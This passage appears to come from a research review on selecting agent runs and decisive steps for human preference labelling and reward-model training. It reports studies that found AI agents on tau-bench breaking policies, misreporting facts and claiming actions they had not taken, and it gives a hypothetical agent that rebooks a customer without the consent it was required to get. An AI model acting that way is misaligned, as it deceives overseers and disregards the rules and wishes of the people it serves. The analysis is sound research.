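- **Environment** signs cover rate limits, outages and conversations that outgrow the model's memory.

None of this filtering needs a call to a language model. The conversation rules look for set phrases, allowing for typing errors, and measure how similar nearby messages are, which catches a customer who rewords a question without complaining. The execution rules classify the result of each tool call and then search the sequence of calls for patterns: the same call with the same inputs, the same call with slightly different inputs each time, or a repeated cycle of several tools. Environment signs, such as outages, are not used to choose runs for training. An outage doesn't show how good the agent's decisions were, and a model trained on such runs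 could learn a false lesson.

For the test, Chen and colleagues used public runs from tau-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They took 100 runs at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 that ranked highly on a combination of interaction and execution signs. They shuffled all 300 together, and three annotators who knew agents well read every run without knowing how it had been picked. A run counted as informative if at least two annotators judged that it held enough concrete evidence for a developer to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

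| Filter | Informative runs | Among failed runs | Among successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54 of 100 | 28 of 37 | 26 of 63 |
| Ten or more user messages | 74 of 100 | 59 of 70 | 15 of 30 |
| Behavioural signs | 82 of 100 | 50 of 52 | 32 of 48 |

The signs clearly beat random sampling. Their lead over the length filter is much less certain, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 23% of the time if the two filters were equally good (p = 0.232).

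The length filter also strongly favoured failed runs, which are easier to learn from. When Chen and colleagues reweighted all three samples to match the random sample's mix of failures and successes, the signs scored 77.6 per cent and the length filter 62.7. But about two thirds of that 15-point gap comes from the successful runs, where the signs scored 32 of 48 and the length filter 15 of 30, a difference that is not statistically significant. A team that already filters by length therefore has only weak evidence that the signs would do much better, although they take so little computation that the team would lose little by trying them.

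In the random sample, 26 of the 54 informative runs were successes. An outcome filter that kept only failures would have discarded nearly half of the informative runs.

Annotators often disagreed about which runs were informative. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.477 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. One annotator called 57 per cent of the runs informative and another 74 per cent. Each annotator read runs from all three filters, so these differences don't favour any filter, but they make the absolute rates less reliable. The annotators agreed much more about the main reason a run was informative, with an AC1 of 0.829 on the 130 runs that all three annotators found informative.

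If the same rates held for coding runs that take an expert 40 minutes to read, each informative run would cost $136 with random sampling, $99 with the length filter and $89 with the signs. Tau-bench may overstate or understate the difference. In its airline tasks, every filter scored between 86 and 96 per cent, so there was little to gain. In the shop tasks, the signs scored 78 per cent, the length filter 66 and random sampling 35.

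The study is only indirect evidence about reward learning, because it measured usefulness to developers and trained no reward model. A run can be useful to a developer but not for training a reward model. If a tool crashes five times in a run, the developer has something obvious to fix, but a labeller's verdict on that run adds almost no information if the reward model already gives such runs a low score. Chen and colleagues propose turning the chosen runs into preference pairs by generating alternative continuations, but leave that to future work. They also meant the signs to find examples of exemplary service, but only 2 of the 82 informative runs fit that description. Simulated customers may show satisfaction less often than real ones. All three researchers work for DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing vendor with a commercial interest in cheap tools for people who run agents.

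### Convincing wrong answers

An older filter combined the outcome with a model's score, and its developers did train reward models. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a language model's solutions to hard mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. The product of those probabilities is the score for the whole solution.

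A solution full of obvious blunders is a poor use of a labeller's time, so the OpenAI team looked for wrong but convincing solutions, whose final answers failed an automatic check but which the current reward model scored highly. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities the model gives its steps. If the model gives all five steps of a wrong solution a probability of 0.98, the score is 0.90. If it gives one of those steps only 0.10, the score falls to 0.09. The model probably already detects the mistake in the low-scoring solution, and a labeller would mostly confirm it. The model must have misjudged some part of the high-scoring solution, unless the answer check itself was wrong, which occasionally happened.

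Unlike the 2017 disagreement rule, a failed answer check does not depend on the reward model, so it reveals even errors that the reward model makes with full confidence.

Most of the labelling ran in ten rounds. In each round the team generated several solutions per problem, showed people the wrong ones that the reward model scored highest, and then retrained the model on all the labels collected so far. The training set came to about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The filter greatly increased the share of wrong solutions. In a small opening phase, which used a different method, 85.1 per cent of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, but in the ten filtered rounds only 13.2 per cent did. Most individual steps were still correct, partly because labelling stopped at the first mistake. The team considered the set too skewed towards wrong solutions to train an alternative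 reward model that judges only whole solutions.

Lightman and colleagues report that this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. No human labeller took part in that measurement. Running the comparison with people would have cost too much, so the finished large reward model stood in for them and labelled solutions for smaller ones:

1. A small selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem.
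2. Each training set took 80 per cent of its solutions from the most convincing wrong ones and 20 per cent from the most convincing of those left, right or wrong.
3. The large model labelled the steps, and a new small reward model trained on the labels.
4. The team had each new model pick the best of 500 solutions to every test problem and recorded how often the pick was correct.

They then plotted this success rate against training set size, fitted one line with selection and one without, and compared the slopes. So the figure of 2.6 describes a trend over the sizes they tried, with a labeller that does not get tired of looking for subtle mistakes. The largest selected set, which used 200 of every 1,000 solutions and so left the filter less to choose from, fell slightly below its line. Retraining the selector between rounds, as they had done in the human project, made the process unstable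 for reasons they could not diagnose and brought no improvement.

Even so, this is better evidence than *Signals* offers that a filter helps training, because it measures what the reward model could do afterwards. The evidence is limited because the method needs an easy and reliable way to check answers, and its labels mark steps as right or wrong instead of comparing two runs.

### Quality gates before preference labelling

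Some projects need the opposite filter, which passes only successful runs to the labellers. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) at the ride-hailing company Didi wanted to know how much a ride-booking agent's extra work bothers people. They distinguished extra messages to the user from extra tool calls in the background, such as another search for an address. They needed pairs of successful runs of the same task, because labellers would simply prefer a success to a failure, and a harder task needs more messages.

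They therefore built a filter from three language models. Each model judges a run three times against the task's requirements and the final state of the booking system, and the majority of those judgments is its verdict. The run passes if at least two of the three models accept it. Pairs come only from passing runs of the same task, and the sampler works through the tasks in turn so that none dominates. They made sure it includes pairs that differ only in messages, pairs that differ only in tool calls, and pairs in which one agent used more tools but fewer messages, because without this last kind the answers would give little information about the trade-off between the two.

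The team collected 320 human votes on pairs drawn from 3,168 runs of 44 tasks, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with one weight for unnecessary messages and one for unnecessary tool calls. An unnecessary message was weighted about twice as heavily as an unnecessary tool call. The fitted score predicted 78.7 per cent of the preferences in 80 votes on 14 other tasks, excluding ties. It was right 90.6 per cent of the time when the runs differed in messages, but only half the time when they differed in tool calls alone. A count of calls cannot distinguish a wasted search from a useful check, and people were evenly split on those pairs, with 11 votes for fewer calls and 11 for more.

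To test the gate, one person judged 75 runs without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with it on 90.7 per cent. They agreed on every run by the stronger half of the 24 agents and on 84 per cent of runs by the weaker half. In five of the seven disagreements, the panel had wrongly rejected the run, which mainly reduces the amount of data. The two runs it wrongly accepted matter more, because labellers who assume that both runs in a comparison succeeded may reward an agent for quickly doing the wrong thing.

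The 320 votes contain no evidence about failed runs, so the *RideWay* score has to assign them zero by rule. A project that trained a reward model on gated pairs would need a similar rule, or would need to include some failed runs in its queries. Otherwise the model would have to extrapolate whenever the policy failed.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

When AI judges are good enough for most of the work, a project can have them label everything and send people only the items the judges are likely to get wrong. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* describes such a router for tasks like judging whether a generated image matches its description. The router follows the AI labeller's written reasoning step by step and can hand the item to a person before the AI reaches a verdict, which saves the remaining computation. A separate model estimates how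 likely a human is to disagree with the AI, and the available human time goes to the items with the highest estimates. In the experiments, this gave more accurate labels than the alternatives for the same amount of human work. But a person can check an image in seconds, and a needless referral wastes far more time when the item is a 40-minute run.

Routing works for comparisons too. HyPER (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures of human and AI labels, then uses those predictions to decide whether a human or an AI labels each comparison. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER's experiments covered reward models and choosing the best response from a batch, but did not establish whether the gains carry over to training a policy.

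A more cautious scheme uses AI votes to decide how many people look at an item. In *CropReward* (2026), a study of how people like their photographs cropped, five models voted on each of 106,995 pairs. Unanimous pairs went to two people, pairs split 4–1 or 3–1–1 went to four, and the most divided pairs went to six. The people did not see the votes, and every final label was human, so two people could overrule five models that shared a mistake. This scheme takes a lot of time when the items are long runs, and *OSReward* added reviewers only when people disagreed. Three annotators read each run, and two senior reviewers settled split verdicts together. The labelling took roughly 800 hours in all.

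### Summaries for expert reviewers

A project can also keep a run in the pool but shorten what the expert reads. The keynote talk *From Scores to Process Evidence* presents Automated Information Triage, a method for evaluations in which runs are costly, few and too long to review consistently. Experts first decide what the evaluation should establish, what counts as success, which milestones matter and how reviewers should score them. Programs then scan the transcripts and the files the agent produced, and a language model adds judgements. The reviewer gets a narrative of the run, a list of key decision points and links to the evidence in the original record.

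Reviewers can easily use the links to check what a summary includes, but they are unlikely to notice what it leaves out, so an omission in effect filters out part of the run. The talk leaves open whether the signals are valid, whether they transfer to new tasks, and at what point helping a reviewer becomes judging on the reviewer's behalf. The summaries also depend on identifying reasonably well the step at which a run went wrong, which is a hard problem in itself.

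### A successful run with no warning signs

Suppose an airline requires its agent to read back any booking change and get the customer's consent before making it. A customer asks for a later flight, and the agent picks one and rebooks her immediately, without asking. The flight happens to suit her, and she thanks the agent. The final state of the database is correct, the conversation is short, and no tool returns an error.

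A filter that keeps only failed runs drops this one, and so does a filter that keeps only long ones. The rules in *Signals* detect no fault in it. They may even select it as a model of good service because of the thanks, and then a labeller has to know the airline's rules to see the fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules miss fluent but wrong runs, and recommend adding outcome checks or checks specific to the field. An outcome check does not help here, because the outcome is right. A filter that selects convincing wrong answers also excludes the run because its outcome is right. In 2023, this kind of filter kept most solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning away from labellers.

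A panel like the one in *RideWay* would catch the fault if the task's requirements mentioned consent. Otherwise, the run would go to labellers who judge only efficiency, and they might well prefer it because the agent skipped a question. A router would send the run to a person only if it expected the AI labeller to be wrong.

Such runs seem to be common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined the successes of three models on tau-bench. It counted a success as corrupt if the agent had broken a rule, misreported a rule or a fact, claimed an action it had not taken, ignored the user's wishes or left a question unanswered. In the airline tasks, the share of successes that were corrupt ranged from about 27 per cent for GPT-5 to 78 per cent for Mistral-Large-3. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. The researchers checked by hand all 131 airline successes judged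 corrupt and confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent of them, so few were false alarms, but this check could not find violations that GPT-5 had missed.

These counts treat trivial and serious violations alike. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on tau-bench's successor. One very common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which can be harmless. The signs in *Signals* also picked out some corrupt successes, which were informative because the agent had broken a policy.

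Only random sampling gives the airline run the same chance of selection as any other. If one run in four has a fault like this, ten random runs will include at least one of them 94 per cent of the time. If one run in a hundred has it, the same chance requires about 300 random runs, which is 200 hours of reading at 40 minutes a run, and the reader still has to notice the fault. For rare faults, it is quicker to write a specific check, such as a program that flags every booking change made before the customer said yes. But somebody has to think of the fault first, and reading random runs can show which checks to write.

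## What makes a moment decisive

A run that passes the filter can still contain hundreds of steps, most of which make little difference to the result. A **decisive moment** is a step where the choice of action strongly affects the result. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a car journey. In a city, missing a turn hardly matters if the next one leads to the destination about as quickly, but missing a motorway exit can mean a long detour. Researchers have measured how decisive a moment is in at least five ways, which can rank the same two moments in opposite orders.

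### Action values

A **state** is the situation an agent is in at a given step, such as the positions of Pac-Man, the ghosts and the remaining food. The **action value** $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its usual policy from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots \mid \text{state } s,\ \text{action } a\,\big]$$

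where $r_0$ is the reward for the present step and the later terms are the rewards for the steps that follow. Suppose Pac-Man reaches a junction. If he turns left, he collects 300 more points on average before a ghost catches him, and if he turns right, a ghost catches him at once. The action values are 300 and 0, so the choice matters a great deal. If both were 300, it would not matter at all.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate action values, because an agent that knows them can act well by always choosing the highest-valued action. For these agents, measuring the importance of a state takes almost no extra computation. Language-model agents usually come without action values, so a project has to estimate them, for instance by rerunning the agent many times from the same point.

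### Five measures of importance

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, worked on a problem much like labelling. A trained agent taught a beginner by suggesting actions, but could give only a fixed number of suggestions, because a human student would have limited patience and attention. Torrey and Taylor had the teacher save its advice for important states, and defined importance as the value of the best action minus the value of the worst:

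$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The formula comes from a 1996 thesis by J. A. Clouse, who used it as a rough measure of a learner's confidence. In Pac-Man, the teacher could give up to 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Students learned slightly but consistently faster when the teacher saved its advice for important states than when it gave all its advice at the start. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds of importance for each teacher and reported the best, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* later extended the approach to human teachers, whose attention is also limited.

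*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines a critical state as one in which the policy greatly prefers a small set of actions to all the others. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold. In practice, Huang and colleagues got more reliable results from action values, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy without changing its behaviour. If a motor treats every command above 1 as 1, for example, a policy can spread its commands between 1 and 5 and look undecided while always doing the same thing. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) describes critical states as those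 in which one action is worth much more than the others. The best action value minus the average of all of them is a simple way to express that.

A fourth measure, the value of the best action minus the value of the second best, appears in *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022), which credits it to Huber and colleagues.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from the return $G$, the total reward that the agent goes on to collect. Before the agent acts, the return is uncertain both because the agent could take different actions and because chance plays a part whatever it does. Karino and colleagues define importance as the average fall in the variance of the return once the action is fixed:

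$$SI(s) = \mathrm{Var}[G \mid s] - \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s,a]\big] = \mathrm{Var}_a\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

The second equality follows from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the return into the average variance within each action and the variance between the actions' averages. The within-action part cancels, and the averages are the action values. Suppose every action in some state leads to a coin toss for 0 or 100 points. The return has a variance of 2,500, but the agent's choice doesn't change the odds, so every action value is 50 and the importance is zero.

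In a maze of 121 cells, divided by a column of cliffs with a single gap, this measure was highest in the gap. In the Atari game Breakout, it was high when the agent had to move the paddle to reach the ball and low once a hit was certain. The measure also works for robots whose actions are continuous torques. For these, Karino and colleagues estimated the variance from 1,000 random actions. They treated the top 10 per cent of states as critical and made the agent take its best-known action in those states 95 per cent of the time. In the maze, this agent needed a median of 6,450 steps to learn the shortest path, compared with 22,815 for an agent that explored in the same way everywhere.

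### Two states that the measures rank differently

Suppose state A has three actions with values of 10, 9.5 and 0, and state B has three with values of 10, 2 and 2.

| Measure | State A | State B | More important state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 10 | 8 | A |
| Best minus average | 3.5 | 5.3 | B |
| Best minus second best | 0.5 | 8 | B |
| Entropy of the policy (lower is more critical) | 0.96 bits | 0.01 bits | B |
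| Variance of the action values | 21.2 | 14.2 | A |

The entropy figures are for a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. A policy that always takes the best action would have zero entropy in both states, so entropy could not distinguish the two.

The difference in value between the best and worst actions measures how much the agent could lose by making the worst possible mistake. This measure suits a game with four moves, but Amir and Amir warn that it may make no sense when there are many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. A language-model agent with access to a command line could delete all the files at almost any step, so nearly every step would count as important.

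The value of the best action minus the average value of all actions is the expected loss from picking an action at random. The value of the best action minus that of the second best is the loss from the smallest mistake, and is high only if there is a single right action. If two actions are equally good and the third is disastrous, this second gap is zero, even though a careless agent could ruin the run by choosing the third.

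Entropy shows how firmly the policy prefers some actions, whatever the stakes. An agent can be certain about something trivial, or certain and wrong.

The variance measures how much the result depends on which action the agent takes. Karino and colleagues weight all actions equally. If they weighted actions by the example's policy instead, the variance would be below 0.1 in both states, because that policy almost never takes a bad action.

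All five score a state, but a labeller usually compares two particular continuations. In state A, actions worth 10 and 9.5 are hardly worth comparing, while a pair worth 10 and 0 contains a serious mistake. The difference in value between the two actions shown is what matters for such a query, so a selection rule has to choose the actions as well as the state.

### The HIGHLIGHTS study

Amir and Amir used best minus worst to choose clips for short video summaries of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. Their program ran each agent for 50 games and kept the five most important moments, leaving a gap after each pick so that the clips did not overlap. Each clip lasted 40 steps, including 10 after the chosen moment. To vary the situations shown, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compared each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and kept the more important of the two.

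Three agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants recruited online learned the rules, passed a quiz, watched summaries of two agents side by side with the score hidden, and chose the agent they wanted to play for them. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Every participant saw all the kinds of summary in their experiment. The first experiment had 40 participants and included summaries made from random clips and from the first clips of play. The second had 48 participants and added the variant.

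| Comparison | Odds ratio for choosing the better agent |
|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips (experiment 1) | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips (experiment 1) | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips (experiment 2) | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips (experiment 2) | 5.15 |

If people chose correctly half the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would raise that to 70 per cent, and one of 5.15 to 84 per cent. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games in the first experiment, but for all three pairs in the second. The variant did significantly better than the basic version only on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games.

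The first clips were particularly misleading when participants compared the weakest agent with the strongest, apparently because the strongest took more risks early in the game. In the first experiment, participants comparing the middle pair of agents chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't realise what a summary has left out. If labellers don't realise it either, a project can't judge its selection rule by asking them how confident they feel.

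The study tested how well people understood agents and did not fit a reward model to their answers. The clips that best reveal an agent's skill need not be the most useful for training a reward model. The study also compared agents of very different ability in a game where mistakes are easy to see. Even for understanding agents, clips may not be better than text. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), participants identified agents in simple grid worlds at least as well from a language model's written summaries as from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

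### Disagreement between two policies

Two good agents may do the same thing at every important moment, so separate summaries of them can look alike. Amitai and Amir therefore looked for states in which two agents would act differently. One agent plays, and at every step the program checks what the other would do. If the actions differ, the program lets the second agent take over for a few steps, records what happens, and returns the simulator to the point where they split. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed.

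Many disagreements have no consequences. One driver overtakes on the left, the other on the right, and a few seconds later both are in the same place. The program therefore ignores how strongly the agents disagreed at the start and ranks each split by where it led:

$$\text{importance} = \big|\,V(s_1) - V(s_2)\,\big|$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states the two branches reach after the same number of steps. $V$ is the value of a state according to both agents, added together after rescaling each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1. If the agents value the end of one branch at 0.9 and 0.8 and the end of the other at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.2. If both branches end in the same state, it is zero.

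Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 people on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. All three agents played decently, so careless guesses about their skill could easily be wrong. In all three pairings, people who saw the disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. HIGHLIGHTS in this study scored moments by the value of the best action minus that of the second best. One of its clips showed the strongest agent hopping between logs, which viewers took for indecision. In a second study, 45 people judged which of two driving agents had more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. The method did significantly better in only one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

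This method is useful for labelling because it produces forks, in which both continuations start from the same state, unlike most pairs in the 2017 study. It requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and two policies that differ in useful ways. If both agents make the same mistake, the program finds no disagreement and nobody sees the mistake. The 2017 selection rule also looked for disagreement, but between reward models predicting a labeller's answer. That disagreement reflects uncertainty about the reward, not how much an action changes the outcome.

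### Doorways and typical behaviour

Some researchers call a state important for reasons unrelated to how bad a mistake there would be. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) looks for intermediate goals. In a grid of four connected rooms, its method picks out the doorways, because many of the policy's likely paths pass through them. But an agent that turns away from a doorway can often walk back and lose only a few steps. Karino and colleagues raise this objection to similar methods that look for bottlenecks.

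Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose states from which a person could work out what the agent does elsewhere. They found that people generalise from examples differently in different contexts, so the best examples depend on the viewer as well as the agent. Ordinary behaviour can be very useful for predicting what the agent does elsewhere, even when no single step is decisive.

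### Harm that builds up slowly

A delivery robot sets out with 100 units of charge and needs 80 to make all its deliveries, for which it earns a single reward at the end. On the way it makes 30 needless detours that use one unit each, so its battery runs out before it finishes. Avoiding any one detour would not have saved the run, because the other 29 would still have drained the battery. An action's value is the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy, so at every detour, going straight and taking the detour both have a value of zero. Every measure that uses these values therefore rates each detour as unimportant, even though the detours together caused the run to fail.

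Assuming perfect behaviour afterwards gives a different but equally odd answer. The robot can take 20 detours and still succeed, so only the twenty-first is decisive, even though to a labeller it looks like just another short detour.

Longer comparisons work better here. Amir and Amir suggest computing importance for a whole trajectory instead of a single state. A clip that covers all 30 detours, shown next to one without any, would make the waste obvious. The branches in Amitai and Amir's study lasted only 5 steps in Frogger and 10 on the motorway, too short to show this kind of harm. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) measures how earlier states and actions influence later actions, such as how today's humidity affects how much an agent waters crops tomorrow. That could help trace a habit to its source, but the method needs a diagram of causes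 and effects for the task, and it explains the agent's choices without showing whether they did any harm.

### Moments that matter only because the policy is bad

Suppose a driving agent reaches a junction where it can take either of two equally fast roads. The road on the right has a roundabout, and the agent usually crashes at roundabouts, so its action values might be 10 for left and 2 for right. For a competent driver, both values would be 10 and the choice would not matter.

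A labeller who watches both continuations to the end will prefer the left turn. The reward model may then learn that turning right is bad, when the fault is in how the agent drives at the roundabout. If the clips end before the crash, the labeller sees two reasonable turns and has little reason to prefer either. A query that starts at the roundabout and compares two ways of entering it would be more useful.

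Action values from a better policy avoid the problem. Torrey and Taylor measured importance with the trained teacher's values rather than the student's for a similar reason. Frontier projects seldom have a better policy to use. Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents, which would show that the junction matters to only one of them. This might also help with the opposite error, in which a weak agent's action values give a low importance score to a state that people would consider important. But agents with the same training may share a weakness, which combining their scores would not reveal.

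### Important states in which the right action is obvious

A car approaching a red light with people on the crossing is in a very important state by almost any measure. But if the agent always stops and the reward model already gives running the light a very low score, the labeller's answer is predictable. An answer that is 99 per cent certain carries only about 0.08 bits of information.

Torrey and Taylor faced the same problem with advice, which a teacher wastes if the student was already going to act correctly. In one version of their experiment, the student announced its next action, and the teacher gave advice only if the state was important and the action was wrong. This consistently worked better in Pac-Man than advising based on importance alone. In another version, the teacher had to predict the student's action. This also helped in most of the Pac-Man tests, where the predictions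 were usually about 80 to 86 per cent accurate, but it did slightly worse than importance alone in a test where accuracy fell to 61 per cent.

Labelling differs from this set-up because no teacher already knows the right action. A project can look for important states where the agent's behaviour varies between runs or where the reward model is unsure, but the reward model's uncertainty is a separate property that needs its own measure. Obvious moments still help people decide whether to trust an agent. For example, a passenger would want to know that a self-driving car stops at red lights.

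### The circularity objection

Action values are sums of expected reward, and the labels are supposed to supply the reward. A project with correct action values could train the agent on them directly and would not need labellers. If it uses values from an unfinished reward model, it may pick the wrong moments and leave the model's errors uncorrected. Suppose the reward model gives no weight to whom an agent emails. Sending a report to the right client then has the same value as sending it to the wrong one. The selection rule rates the moment as unimportant, so no labeller sees it and the reward model never learns that the recipient matters.

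One reply is to start with a rough reward model and improve it in rounds, as the 2017 system did for its own selection rule. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, show that a learned reward is enough to compute importance. They trained a policy on it, favoured states where the policy had low entropy, and paired the original continuation with an alternative from the same state. They wanted to explain the reward function and tested the pairs on a neural network instead of a person, so the work doesn't show that such pairs improve the reward.

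Rough values may also be good enough because a selection rule only has to rank moments. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, and so does adding a constant to the reward for every step if all runs have the same length. But if one action ends the run at once and another lets it continue for 100 steps, adding 0.1 per step changes the gap between their values by about 10. Comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine that constant, so the importance of such a moment can depend on an arbitrary choice of constant.

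A project can also choose moments using a reward other than the one it is trying to learn, so that it doesn't need the learned reward to decide what to compare. For a coding agent, this could be whether the final program passes its tests. The decisive moments are then the steps that change the chance of passing, and labellers can judge aspects of those steps that the tests don't measure. This method would still miss an email to the wrong client if the tests passed either way.

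Other measures don't need a reward at the moment of selection. Entropy requires only the policy's probabilities, and a program can detect that two policies chose different actions without knowing which is better. Amitai and Amir still needed action values to rank the disagreements, and most policies were shaped by a reward during training. A policy that learned by imitating people depends less on a reward, but its entropy is a weak indicator of how much the choice of action matters.

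The objection shows where selecting by decisiveness is weakest, but doesn't rule it out. An early reward model that already recognises crashes can help find more moments that lead to crashes. It is much less likely to find a kind of harm to which it gives no weight, where new labels would be most valuable. Reserving part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen moments gives labellers some chance of seeing such harm.

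## Finding the decisive step in a long run

A project without action values can look for the step that decided a language-model agent's run by rerunning the agent from successive points, having a model read the run and name the step, or asking labellers to mark it. Rerunning takes the most computing and works only if there is a way to check the results. Having a model read the run takes little computing, but the model often picks the wrong step. Labellers can search for the step without reruns or a model, but searching takes up the time that the project was trying to save.

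### Rerunning the agent from successive steps

Suppose a coding agent took 50 steps and its program failed the tests. To find where the run went wrong, an engineer can:

1. restore the files, the conversation and everything else to their state after step 1;
2. let the agent continue from there 20 times and count how often it passes the tests;
3. repeat this after step 2, step 3 and so on;
4. look for the step where the success rate drops sharply.

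If the agent passes in 14 of 20 reruns from the end of step 30 but only 4 of 20 from the end of step 31, step 31 was probably the decisive mistake. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the drop in pass rate estimates how much worse step 31 was than the agent's average step at that point.

Fifty steps with 20 reruns each make 1,000 runs. Reruns from later steps are shorter, so the computing comes to about half that of 1,000 full runs. Even then, the success rates are rough. At a true rate of 0.7,

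$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

so 20 reruns will often show 0.6 or 0.8 instead. The difference between two neighbouring rates has a standard error of about 0.14. If the true rate stayed at 0.7 throughout the run, chance alone would produce two or three drops of more than 0.24. Halving the error takes four times as many reruns.

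Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, used a threshold that allows for this noise. They reran language models' solutions to mathematics problems from successive tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. At each position they sampled 64 continuations and checked the final answers. They call a token a "cliff" if the success rate drops there by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors of the difference. In one solution the rate fell from 0.44 to 0.16, a drop of 0.28. The threshold for that drop is 0.23 with 64 reruns, so the token is a cliff, but with only 20 reruns the threshold would be 0.33 and the drop would be too small to count.

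The reruns took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs for 1,610 solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution, even though the team stopped early when a solution looked hopeless. To check that cliffs cause failures, the team sampled new continuations of failed solutions from just before and just after the first cliff. On a set of school problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 60 per cent of the time when it continued from before the cliff and 23 per cent of the time when it continued from after it.

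Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 32.4 per cent still ended in the right answer. In the solution above, the success rate later rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. Neither of that solution's two cliffs was at the number the model had miscalculated, so a labeller looking for the mistake would have marked a different place.

Agent runs are harder to repeat than mathematics solutions because an agent's actions change things outside the conversation. An engineer can restore files from a copy but can't unsend an email, so the method needs a simulated or disposable environment.

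Every rerun also needs a verdict. An expert would need hundreds of hours to read the 1,000 reruns needed to locate one step in one run. An AI judge could replace the expert, but its errors would make the step's effect look smaller. If it accepted 71.8 per cent of valid runs and 10 per cent of invalid ones, like Lù and colleagues' best judge on harder cases, a true drop in the share of valid runs from 0.7 to 0.2 would look like a drop from 0.53 to 0.22. That drop would still be noticeable, but detecting it reliably would take roughly two and a half times as many reruns, and more if the judge's errors depend on which step the agent took.

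### Binary search and pivotal tokens

A binary search needs far fewer reruns than measuring the success rate at every step. The engineer first measures the rate at the start of the failed run, where it might be 0.7. At the end it is 0. If the rate halfway through is still about 0.7, the drop lies in the second half; if it is already near 0, the drop lies in the first. In a 50-step run, six halvings locate the step where the rate drops. At 20 reruns per measurement, the search takes 140 reruns, including those at the start, instead of 1,000.

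Searching only one half of the run at each stage is valid if the success rate moves in one direction, or nearly so, and most of the change happens at one step. If the rate halfway through is 0.35, both halves contain a drop and the search has to continue in both. If the rate falls at step 10 and recovers by step 20, measurements at steps 5 and 25 give the same rate, and the search skips everything between them. A slow decline over all 50 steps has no decisive step. Noise in a single set of 20 reruns can also send the search into the wrong half.

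Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early version of this search for language models, called pivotal token search. The program compares the success rates at the two ends of a stretch of text. If they differ by less than a set amount, it leaves the stretch alone. Otherwise it splits the stretch in two and repeats the process on each part, until it reaches single tokens. It keeps the tokens at which the success rate changes sharply, up or down. According to the report, every token the search finds is pivotal, but it is sure to find all of them only if the success rate is nearly monotone, meaning that it moves almost entirely in one direction. The recoveries that Ko and colleagues saw suggest that this condition often fails.

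Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one of the report's examples, the model can solve an equation by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are correct, but this model reaches the right answer more often with one of them. A mathematician asked to compare the two would have no reason to prefer either. A sharp change in the success rate identifies a step that matters for this agent, which may not be a step that a person would object to.

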